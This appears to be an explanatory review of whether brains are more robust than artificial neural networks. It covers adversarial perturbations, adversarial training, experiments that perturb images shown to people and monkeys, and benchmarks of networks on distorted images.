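# Are brains more robust than artificial neural networks, and what should machine learning copy from them?

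## What does it mean for a brain or an artificial network to be robust?

Robustness is the ability to keep performing a task under a stated kind and size of disturbance. Researchers have long debated whether brains are more robust than artificial neural networks, the trained computer models behind image recognition and chatbots, and why they might be. People recognise a friend through fog, still ride a bicycle after learning to drive, and keep their speech while some of their nerve cells die. But an image-recognition network may mistake a chihuahua for a microwave oven after a change to the photograph that no person can see. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, gives this example and describes the sensory systems of current AI as brittle and those of the brain as robust.

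Explanations of the difference tend to involve three features of the brain: it organises itself, it signals with analog voltages and chemicals, and it keeps changing its own connections. Judging these explanations requires a rough understanding of the parts of brains and artificial networks.

### Nerve cells and artificial units

A nerve cell receives signals from other nerve cells at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, an arriving electrical pulse, or spike, releases a chemical transmitter that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The receiving cell adds these changes together along its branches (the dendrites) and fires its own spike once the total is high enough. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with activity. This synaptic plasticity is the main basis of learning in brains, though nobody yet knows the exact rule it follows.

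An artificial unit copies a neuron's summing of inputs and little else. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) notes that this leaves out, among other things, the brain's intricate architecture and its variety of cell types, from inhibitory cells to glia, the non-spiking cells found alongside neurons.

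Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. The network processes some examples, and a formula scores its errors. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the score would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradient. Each weight is adjusted slightly to lower the error, and the process repeats many times. Brains probably do not learn this way. Etter explains that backpropagation needs error signals to travel backwards through exact copies of the forward weights, whereas synapses generally carry signals in one direction.

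Backpropagation can also easily compute how the error would change if a pixel's value rose slightly. This matters a good deal for robustness because anyone who wants to make the network fail can use this information.

### Four failures

"Brittleness" refers loosely to at least four problems. The best known is error on altered inputs, where the image, sound or text changes but the network's weights do not. Some alterations are common corruptions, such as blur, noise or fog, that are not aimed at any network. Others are adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker computes to cause an error. The two need separate measurements because only adversarial perturbations come from a search for the worst case.

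Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of old skills when a network trains on new ones. It is caused by changes to the network's weights, not by corrupted inputs. In an early demonstration, a small network learned the sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and a single round of training on sums involving 2 disrupted its answers to the earlier ones. In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time on a series of tasks gets worse at learning new ones, whether or not it still remembers the old ones. Finally, a system may fail from internal damage or drift, when its parts die or change their properties although the inputs and the task stay the same.

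Writers on biology often fail to distinguish these kinds of robustness. *Connectionism, Complexity, and Living Systems* (2021), a comparison of biological and artificial networks, classes both regeneration after nerve damage and resistance to environmental noise as fault tolerance, and attributes the brain's robustness to its distributed, decentralised layout. But one kind of robustness is little evidence of the others. The review *Neural Networks* (1997) reports that even highly simplified model networks tolerate random and systematic changes to their microscopic details. That tolerance does not imply protection against a change to the input chosen to cause errors.

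### How small changes add up

To measure resistance to altered inputs, researchers first set the largest change they allow, called the perturbation size and usually written epsilon (ε). This limit can apply to the change in each pixel (L-infinity) or to the change over the whole image, calculated as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes (L2). A white-box attack then uses the network's own gradients to search for adversarial perturbations within the limit.

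*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which requires the least computation of these attacks. In a single step, it moves every pixel up or down by epsilon, using the gradient to choose the direction that should increase the network's error. An epsilon of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave a photograph. That corresponds to the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

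Their explanation of why such tiny steps work is that many small changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If every input changes by 0.01, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the sum, and the output moves by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The worst direction therefore moves the output a hundred times as far as a typical random one, although the two perturbations have the same size in both L-infinity and L2.

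More generally, with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the worst-case shift is εmn, while random signs give about εm√n if the weights are similar in magnitude. Quadruple the number of inputs at the same weights and the attacker gains a factor of four, chance only a factor of two. Whether a shift of 1.0 matters depends on how far the output moves in normal use. If the inputs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the output would also have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and a shift of 1.0 would carry it past nearly anything that ordinary inputs produce. (Real pixels do not vary independently, so this is only a guide.)

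Shallow models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of the pixels. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, and 99% after the attack changed the pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to a nerve cell that sums input from thousands of synapses. Brains may still be harder to fool, because inhibition, thresholds, saturation or a better choice of weights could weaken the effect. But being biological is not enough to protect them, so anyone who claims that brains avoid the problem has to explain what disrupts the sum.

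Real deep networks are also more complicated than a sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) compared images with their adversarial versions and found that the two lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's response bends more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This contradicts the assumption that the network behaves as one linear function between them. The worked example shows how small changes can accumulate, but it does not explain why trained networks are as vulnerable as they are.

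The standard engineering defence is adversarial training. As the network learns, its trainers keep generating adversarial perturbations against its current weights and add the altered images, correctly labelled, to the training data. In Goodfellow and colleagues' work on handwritten digits, this cut the error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise instead still got 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked images wrong, depending on the type of noise. But adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of examples the network has seen, lowers accuracy on clean images and takes a lot of computation, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology* (2021). People seem to manage without it, which is one reason researchers looked to the brain for a better defence.

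### The case for the brain

The strongest version of the claim that brains are more robust is roughly as follows. Nerve cells form connections through local interactions, without a central controller, so hardly any single part is indispensable. They signal through voltages and chemistry, whose physics smooths and limits small disturbances before they can spread. They also keep adjusting throughout life, so they can compensate for errors and losses and learn new skills without losing old ones. On this view, artificial networks fail under conditions that brains tolerate because they have none of these properties.

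The engineer Carver Mead connected the three ideas early, in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). He described chips that imitate the retina, in which each pixel compares its brightness with a weighted average of its neighbours'. No two transistors are identical, so under even light an early version produced a random pattern caused only by its mismatched parts. In a later version, ultraviolet light let charge leak onto or off an insulated node in each pixel, and feedback pushed all the outputs towards the same level. Mead argued that the mechanism that corrects for bad parts also lets a system build a model of the world it is exposed to, and he called such a system "self-organizing in the most profound sense".

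Mead expected a whole wafer of these circuits to tolerate a few dead components per square centimetre, whereas a typical digital chip fails if one transistor is defective. This was a forecast, and he quantified only the advantages in power and silicon area. He also held that electronics can emulate anything the nervous system does once people understand the principles, so his argument supports crediting the brain's robustness to its methods but gives little support for crediting it to living material.

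Later proponents mostly take up one part of the case:

- Dresp-Langley (2020), in *Seven properties of self-organization in the human brain*, counts functional resiliency and functional plasticity among those properties and draws lessons from them for the design of "strong" AI.
- Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, credit sparse activity, in which few cells respond at a time, along with mechanisms inside single cells.
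- *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), by Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli, took its cue from the biophysics of dendrites. It proposed pushing units into a saturated range, where a small change to the input barely moves the output.

Mineault and colleagues attribute the brain's robustness more broadly to its architecture and learning algorithms, both products of a vast evolutionary search.

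The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta goes further than any of them in arguing that the brain's material matters. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she argues that no formal description of the brain is likely to be both rich enough to account for everything the brain can do and simple enough to run in a fundamentally different material with a feasible amount of resources. Because brains evolved under pressure to save energy, they signal by using properties that living cells already have, including their chemistry. A digital copy must use a lot of resources to simulate what the cell does with almost no extra effort. If she is right, matching the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and efficiency may require living tissue.

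Her premises are about energy, though, and she offers no test of robustness. One step of her argument even suggests the opposite. She notes that an analog code carries more information per component than a digital one but risks a poor signal-to-noise ratio, and that engineers have accepted the drawbacks of digital to get a cleaner signal. Analog signalling might still make a large network harder to fool, but that would need separate evidence.

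### Three tests

A claim with this many parts can be partly right, so it helps to test each part separately.

A matched test gives the brain and the machine the same task and the same kind and size of disturbance. If the brain does not resist the failure under those conditions, it has no advantage to explain.

To show that a proposed mechanism produces the resistance, an experimenter has to add or remove the mechanism while keeping everything else the same. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020) starts from the observation that the better an image-recognition network predicts responses in the primate primary visual cortex, the better it withstands very small adversarial attacks. This correlation suggests a causal link, but some third property of the networks could be responsible for both.

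A biological mechanism passes the substitute test if it helps a machine more than a non-biological alternative does. If a network with simulated nerve-cell noise beats a plain network, the result is only weak evidence for copying biology when ordinary random numbers, or adversarial training with similar computation, would have done as well. The attack used in the test must also suit the defence, because some defences only hide the gradients that the attack relies on.

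Whether a mechanism makes brains robust and whether it would improve a machine are separate questions. Brains might resist some failure for reasons that are useless in software, and a technique inspired by biology could improve a machine even if brains turn out not to use it.

### Why a fair match is hard

Many comparisons go wrong because they don't test people and networks in the same way. A white-box attack on a person would require the gradients of a brain, which nobody has. Experimenters can instead use attacks that need only a system's answers, altering an image gradually until the answer changes. A network's weights stay the same through any number of these trials, but a person gets tired and remembers earlier versions of the image. People therefore tend to face a weaker attack than networks do, which makes them look more robust than they would in a matched test.

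The familiar demonstrations with adversarial examples are even more lopsided. Mineault and colleagues observe that adversarial examples are by definition inscrutable to humans. An experimenter who collects images that fool a network and look unchanged to people has guaranteed that people will do better, without searching for images that would fool people. One way to avoid this is to target neurons directly. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) did this in monkeys, and its results cast doubt on the brain's advantage.

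Experience is also hard to equalise between people and networks. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Adversarial examples suggest to me that by default ML systems don't necessarily learn what we want them to learn* estimated that ten years of seeing, at 60 frames a second for 12 hours a day, amounts to nearly 9.5 billion frames, compared with some 10 million images in the ImageNet collection. The exact ratio is unreliable, because the eye does not take frames and neighbouring frames would be almost identical anyway, but it is large enough that a gap in robustness could come from practice rather than from the way neurons work. People also start with inherited abilities. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes innate threat detection and feature extraction as evolutionary "pre-training", which has no obvious counterpart in a count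 of images.

The tasks also differ. A network usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person outside the laboratory can look again, move closer or say they don't know. Such details can make people and networks appear to differ when they don't. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) re-examined a reported gap between people and networks in object recognition and found that it did not hold when they made the conditions more equitable.

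Comparisons beyond images, such as those of forgetting and damage, also test brains and networks under different conditions. In a standard forgetting experiment, the network trains on one task and then only on another, whereas people encounter old material again in ordinary life. In a damage experiment, an engineer may delete a tenth of a network's units at once and test it immediately, while a brain that loses cells over many years has had time to adjust.

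## Can small, deliberate changes to an image mislead people and monkeys?

Experimenters don have access to a brain's gradients, so to try to fool people, they can compute a perturbation that misleads an artificial network and then show the altered image to a person. This could work because perturbations often transfer between networks. An image altered to fool one network will often fool another with a different design or different training images, even if the attacker had no access to the second network. If perturbations also transfer to people, then people share at least part of the weakness. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because people might have weaknesses that the network lacks.

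### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed each perturbation against ten image-recognition networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also filtered the networks' input to blur the image away from its centre, as the eye does, so the attack could not rely on detail people cannot see. The perturbation size was 32 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. A change that large is visible, but people with time to look still generally name the object correctly.

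The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of high-contrast noise patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered images, so even a weak effect of the alterations can show up in the error rate. The short glimpse also leaves little time for later visual areas to send feedback to earlier ones, which probably makes the brain work more like these networks, which only send signals forward.

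Any visible texture makes a picture harder to read, so a drop in accuracy alone would prove little. The researchers therefore added the same perturbation to the same photograph upside down, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the object. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

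In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted answer more than half the time in all three groups of images, a preference that poor image quality cannot explain.

Only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. Elsayed and colleagues also found that the images generally did not fool people who had no time limit. They suggested that feedback and sideways connections in the visual system may make unhurried vision more robust, or that unhurried vision may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that forward-only networks do not reveal. They could not distinguish between these explanations with their experiment.

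### Unhurried viewing

Several of the same researchers returned to the question in a larger project, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Its first experiment has the same number of participants, group sizes and perturbation size as the 2018 work, so it appears to be the same data and should not count as a replication. The 2023 paper does add a figure for the effect, with error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the upright perturbation than for the flipped one.

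Some of the effect at epsilon 32 could arise because the upright perturbation covers the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one leaves them clear. When new participants sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made slightly more errors with the upright perturbation (13.5% against 8.9%).

Veerabadran and colleagues then reduced epsilon to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and let people look for as long as they liked. People make few mistakes in naming an image under those conditions, so a simple naming test would probably miss a weak influence. Instead, participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

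- Both copies showed the object in question, for example a cat. One carried a perturbation that made networks more confident of "cat", the other a perturbation that made them less confident.
- One copy carried a perturbation towards a wrong label. The other carried the same perturbation, flipped left to right.
- The copies carried perturbations towards two different wrong labels, and the question alternated between those labels. Participants might have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

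If the perturbations had no influence, people would choose the targeted copy half the time. They chose it 3 to 5 percentage points more often than that in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two (95% confidence intervals). The bias grew with epsilon but was reliable even at epsilon 2.

Each experiment has a possible flaw. A perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The unflipped perturbations distorted the image more visibly than the flipped ones, although a control experiment indicated that participants were not choosing on that basis. Alternating the question deals with both problems, because participants chose differently between the same two images depending on what the researchers asked, and a general difference in image quality could not cause that. However, the question is strange, and people may interpret it in different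 ways.

The influence on people is weak. With the alternating question and epsilon 2, people chose the targeted copy on 52% of trials, while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If we assume, as a simplification, that the perturbation determined some choices and a coin toss determined the rest, then the perturbation determined 4% of the people's choices and about 71% of the network's. The comparison is fairly well matched by the standards of the field, since people and the network saw the same images and made the same kind of choice, and the attack didn't use the inner workings of either. But the perturbations came from artificial networks, which gave people an advantage.

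Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images, and that brain-like wiring is not the main reason they agree. Their perturbations came from two kinds of network. Convolutional networks use layers of local filters that loosely copy the visual cortex, while self-attention networks compare every part of an image with every other part and are not based on the anatomy of vision. Perturbations from both kinds biased people. When participants chose directly between the two, they tended to prefer the self-attention versions, whose perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

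### What agreement is worth

An experiment that forces people to choose can make a weak resemblance look strong. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed this mainly with fooling images, which are patterns that a network confidently labels as an object most people don't see in them. An earlier paper by Zhou and Firestone reported that close to 90% of participants agreed with the network's labels at above-chance rates. In its experiments with 48 images and 48 labels, however, participants had to match the network on only two images to count as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have met this criterion. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance.

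The researchers then varied the wrong answers. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives because all three share that feature. Across ten images tested this way, participants chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. When the alternatives were drawn at random, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident in its labels, even with all 1,000 available. With random alternatives, people had apparently been ruling out implausible answers, and probably few of them saw a volcano in the orange curve.

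This objection applies only in part to small perturbations of photographs. Participants who see two copies of one omelette cannot eliminate either by its general appearance, and because the question alternated, a lucky choice of alternatives is an unlikely explanation. But Dujmović and colleagues rightly point out that human accuracy in the 2018 experiment fell by less than 10%, while networks misclassified the same images with high confidence. A forced choice can show which way a perturbation pushes people, but it does not show that anyone would have misidentified the picture. When Veerabadran's team asked people to classify single images, participants made relatively few errors even at epsilon 16.

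### Attacking a monkey's neurons

None of these attacks used a model fitted to the brain under attack. Guo, Lee and colleagues built such a model for *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, the monkey experiment mentioned earlier. They recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. At each site, an electrode picks up the spikes of nearby cells.

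Let rᵢ(x) be the response of site i to image x, and let δ be a perturbation. The site's sensitivity at perturbation size ε is

sᵢ(x, ε) = max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|, taken over all δ with an L2 size below ε.

This is the largest change that any permitted perturbation causes in the response. The researchers averaged it over many images and divided by the standard deviation of the site's responses to different clean images. A score of 1 means that the worst perturbation moves the response about as far as ordinary photographs typically move it from its average. The same division puts artificial network units, whose outputs are not in spikes per second, on the same scale.

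Finding the maximum is the difficult part, and the team approached it in a loop:

1. They took an adversarially trained network and attached one output for each site. The connections to these outputs started out random.
2. They used the model's gradients to find perturbations that should raise or lower each site's response as much as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the clean and altered images for 100 milliseconds each and counted the spikes.
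4. They retrained the model on the recorded responses and started again the next day with new images.

The loop ran for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the response changes caused by an attack of size 1 grew 2.7-fold. Random noise of the same size, or blending in a little of another photograph, had a much smaller effect. This may be why neuroscientists had not noticed the sensitivity before.

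A perturbation of size 1 is very small. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1.73, the square root of 3, because each of the pixel's three colour values changes by 1. People who tried to detect perturbations of size 1 were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With perturbations of average size 4, an image from a category that normally produced little or no response at a site could produce as strong a response as the site's preferred images.

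The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network, ResNet-50, which agrees with the usual view that brains are more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks, so training against attacks had already made single units at least as robust as these sites.

The monkey's score is also a lower bound, because the formula is defined by the worst possible perturbation and an experimenter can only report the worst one found. Guo and colleagues had the true gradients for the artificial units and kept the best of 100 attempts, but they had only an imperfect model for the monkey. They also subtracted any response change that went against the model's prediction, to avoid mistaking noise for sensitivity, and this too can only lower the score. A better attack would make the sites look more sensitive, which would widen the gap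 with the adversarially trained networks and shrink the sites' tenfold advantage over the standard network. Other monkeys could also differ.

### From single sites to perception

Guo and colleagues described their result as an apparent paradox, since primate vision seems robust although its components are easy to disturb. They suggested that perception may be less robust than people assume, or that some mechanism may correct the errors across many cells. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox, because a system can be more or less robust than its individual neurons. They assume that the monkey was not fooled. If so, a site that prefers pressure gauges but fires strongly at an altered image of a dog shows only that IT does not represent an object's category in a few specialised cells. The assumption is plausible, but the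 monkey's only task was to keep its eyes still, so nobody knows what it would have reported.

The robustness of single cells is a poor guide to the robustness of perception. Suppose that a later brain area recognises dogs from the average response of 100 cells, and that each cell's response varies independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attack that changes one cell's response by 2 shifts the average by only 0.02, well within its normal variation. But an attack on the average might change every cell's response by 0.2 in the same direction. Each change would be well within that cell's normal variation, yet the average would shift by 0.2, twice its standard deviation. Perception could therefore be much more or much less robust than a single cell, depending on whether an attacker can push many cells in a chosen direction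 at once.

Later work from the same MIT laboratory suggests that this is possible, at least on a small scale. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from typically ten IT sites at a time in three monkeys. They fitted a model overnight and used it the next day to push the sites' joint response in a direction chosen in advance. In one case, the goal was to raise one site's activity without changing its neighbours'. The typical shift was 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about two and a half times the size of the unintended shift on a single image. The model predicted more success than the experiment achieved, and it also predicted that no fixed perturbation would work on every photograph. Ten sites are a tiny sample of IT, and a change in their firing does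 not prove a change in what the monkey saw.

Veerabadran and colleagues mention an experiment in which altered pictures of faces influenced the choices of monkeys as well as people, but the alterations were not subtle. Guo and colleagues put the L2 size of the alterations at between 21 and 43.

How well a perturbation works depends heavily on the network used to design it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Prince and colleagues (2026) that controlled neurons better with adversarially trained models than with standard ones. A conference abstract of that work, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The two predicted IT responses to ordinary photographs almost equally well, but differed dramatically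 when used to design images to drive the same sites. According to another abstract, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, the models that fail tend to produce very fine-grained changes, which affect neurons less. So the effects in the earlier human experiments may have been weak partly because the researchers used poorly suited networks to design the images.

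### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used a standard ResNet-50 and versions they had adversarially trained to compute the image perturbations. Their 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The researchers focused on perturbations with an L2 size of up to 30, because they estimated that random changes in this range do not affect what people report. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart on the same measure.

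Perturbations from the standard network hardly changed people's answers. At size 30, perturbations from an adversarially trained network led people to report something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. To compare people with networks fairly, the researchers showed the images to a separately trained copy of the network whose gradients they had not used to make the perturbations. Disrupting people's answers as much as this copy's typically took perturbations about twice as large.

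Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to the effect. This favours one of the two explanations that Elsayed's team left open, that people were vulnerable all along to perturbations that standard networks do not find. If feedback protected unhurried vision, as the other explanation holds, the effect should have weakened as people looked for longer. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has no feedback connections either, so their absence from artificial networks was not what had hidden this vulnerability. The evidence is not conclusive, because 800 milliseconds is still less than a proper look and the perturbations are fairly large.

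The size of these changes also makes it unclear whether a viewer who sees a bird in an altered photograph of a dog has made a mistake or the attacker has drawn a bird. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that with an L2 size above 20, an attacker can change people's answers by pasting in another object. Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal had no effect at these sizes, so their perturbations were unusually efficient. That efficiency doesn't rule out that the attacker drew a bird, and a system that went on reporting "dog" would arguably be missing something in the picture. The agreement between people and adversarially trained networks is also limited, since Reznik and colleagues could design images on which such networks matched human judgments no better than chance.

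Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that optimised language can also persuade people. But an argument works through its meaning and may give people good reason to change their minds, so persuasion does not test whether perception withstands a small disturbance.

The image experiments are easier to compare on a shared scale. If every colour value in a 224-by-224-pixel image changes by the full L-infinity limit, the L2 size of the change is that limit multiplied by √150,528, or about 388. Elsayed's limit of 32 steps out of 255 therefore gives an L2 size of about 49, and Veerabadran's limit of 2 steps gives at most about 3.

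| Experiment | L2 size | Effect on people | Effect on networks not used to compute the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, epsilon 2, unlimited viewing | up to 3 | Chose the targeted copy on 52% of trials (chance: 50%) | 85.3% on the same measure |
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief viewing | about 49 | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the flipped perturbation | Attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time |
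| Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations from a standard network | 30 | Almost none | Large, even at much smaller sizes |
| Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations from an adversarially trained network | 30 | About 90% of answers changed | Similar disruption at about half the size |

People are therefore susceptible to deliberate changes, but the smallest changes have a far weaker measured effect on them than on standard networks. In the one direct comparison, people were only about twice as robust as adversarially trained networks. Even that may overstate the difference, because nobody has yet refined an attack on human vision over several days, as Guo and colleagues did with the monkey.

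## How far have artificial networks closed the gap in recognising altered images?

Most altered images have ordinary causes, such as fog, a cheap camera or heavy compression. For years, people coped with these common corruptions far better than artificial networks. The best networks have now caught up in object recognition, but they still do badly on adversarial perturbations.

### Noise, sketches and silhouettes

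In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 networks on the same distorted pictures. Twelve sets of images had graded distortions such as noise, low contrast or rotation. Five more replaced the photographs with images such as sketches or silhouettes. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a masking pattern, and chose among 16 categories such as chair, dog and aeroplane. As in the experiment by Elsayed's team, the short exposure limited feedback in the visual system, so the results may understate what people can do.

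Networks trained on the usual ImageNet set of about 1.3 million photographs did worse than people. The largest improvement came from training on more images. Networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images came close to human accuracy or passed it, and one of them, Noisy Student, which used 300 million, beat people by a large margin overall. People still did better on five of the 17 sets of altered images: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

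Changes to the learning method mattered less. Three networks trained without labels recognised noisy and low-contrast images unusually well, but ordinary networks did equally well when trained on the same cropped and recoloured copies of images.

These good scores may come from practice, because the hundreds of millions of web images used for training include many that are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, another redraws it in short vertical lines, and a third covers it with small stickers cut from other pictures. Nineteen students looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students, EVA-G (a large image classifier) and GPT-4o (a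 2024 model that handles both images and text).

| Distortion | Average participant | Best participant | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Glitches (shifted strips and colours) | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
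| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

EVA-G's overall lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, it does about as well as the average participant and worse than the best one. Some of the lead may not come from recognising objects. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks use what remains of the background. Using the background is legitimate, but it would fail if the object appeared somewhere unusual.

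Training on particular distortions also helps. When the researchers trained another classifier on images with these six distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are less reliable on altered images than on clean ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of these models under 133 kinds and strengths of corruption. A mild version of "glass blur", which imitates frosted glass, lowered their accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average on one set of questions. Resampling and warping caused the largest drops, up to 34 points, while some corruptions that look much worse had less effect. These drops are measured from the models' own scores on clean images, so they do not show whether people would have done better.

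*DistortBench* (2026) tested people and 18 vision-language models on naming the distortion in an image instead of the object. The people's majority vote was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the best model. The human sample had only 233 images, so that difference could be due to chance.

### Do networks make the same mistakes?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. To compare their mistakes, Geirhos's team used a measure called error consistency:

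κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If each observer is right 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of very different designs tended to fail on the same images, while people failed on others. Some networks trained on large datasets made more human-like errors, particularly on sketches, but a clear difference from people remained across the 17 image sets. Li and colleagues found that this difference persisted in newer networks, whose error consistency with people reached at most about 0.45. They concluded that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

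That conclusion may be too strong, because κ also depends on how much two observers differ in accuracy. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) showed that if the accuracies differ by d, κ cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). A difference of 30 percentage points limits κ to 0.45, even if the better observer fails only on images that the worse one also gets wrong. They also reanalysed the edge drawings and found that the method used to convert a network's 1,000 labels into 16 categories had pushed different networks towards the same wrong answers. People and networks may well use different cues, but part of the reported difference comes from the scoring.

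### Training against attacks

More images from the web do not solve the problem of adversarial perturbations. The standard defence remains adversarial training, which researchers usually write as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over training images x with labels y, of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

L is the error score, f is the network and θ is its weights. The inner part looks for the perturbation δ that raises the error most while changing no pixel by more than epsilon. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the error on that worst case.

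Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so trainers approximate it by repeating small steps of the fast gradient sign method. After each step, they reduce any pixel change that exceeds the limit to the limit itself. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten such steps for every batch of images, so each round of training took about nine times as much computation as normal.

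The resulting networks are much more robust than ordinary ones but far from secure. Reznik and colleagues list scores for four strong ImageNet classifiers against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, at an epsilon of 4/255, or four brightness steps out of 255.

| Classifier | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
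| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Another 17 classifiers, all from the top of a public leaderboard in February 2025, scored between 38.8% and 61.4% under the same attack. There is no comparable score for people. Veerabadran's participants made few errors at four times this epsilon, but the perturbations they saw were designed to fool networks rather than people.

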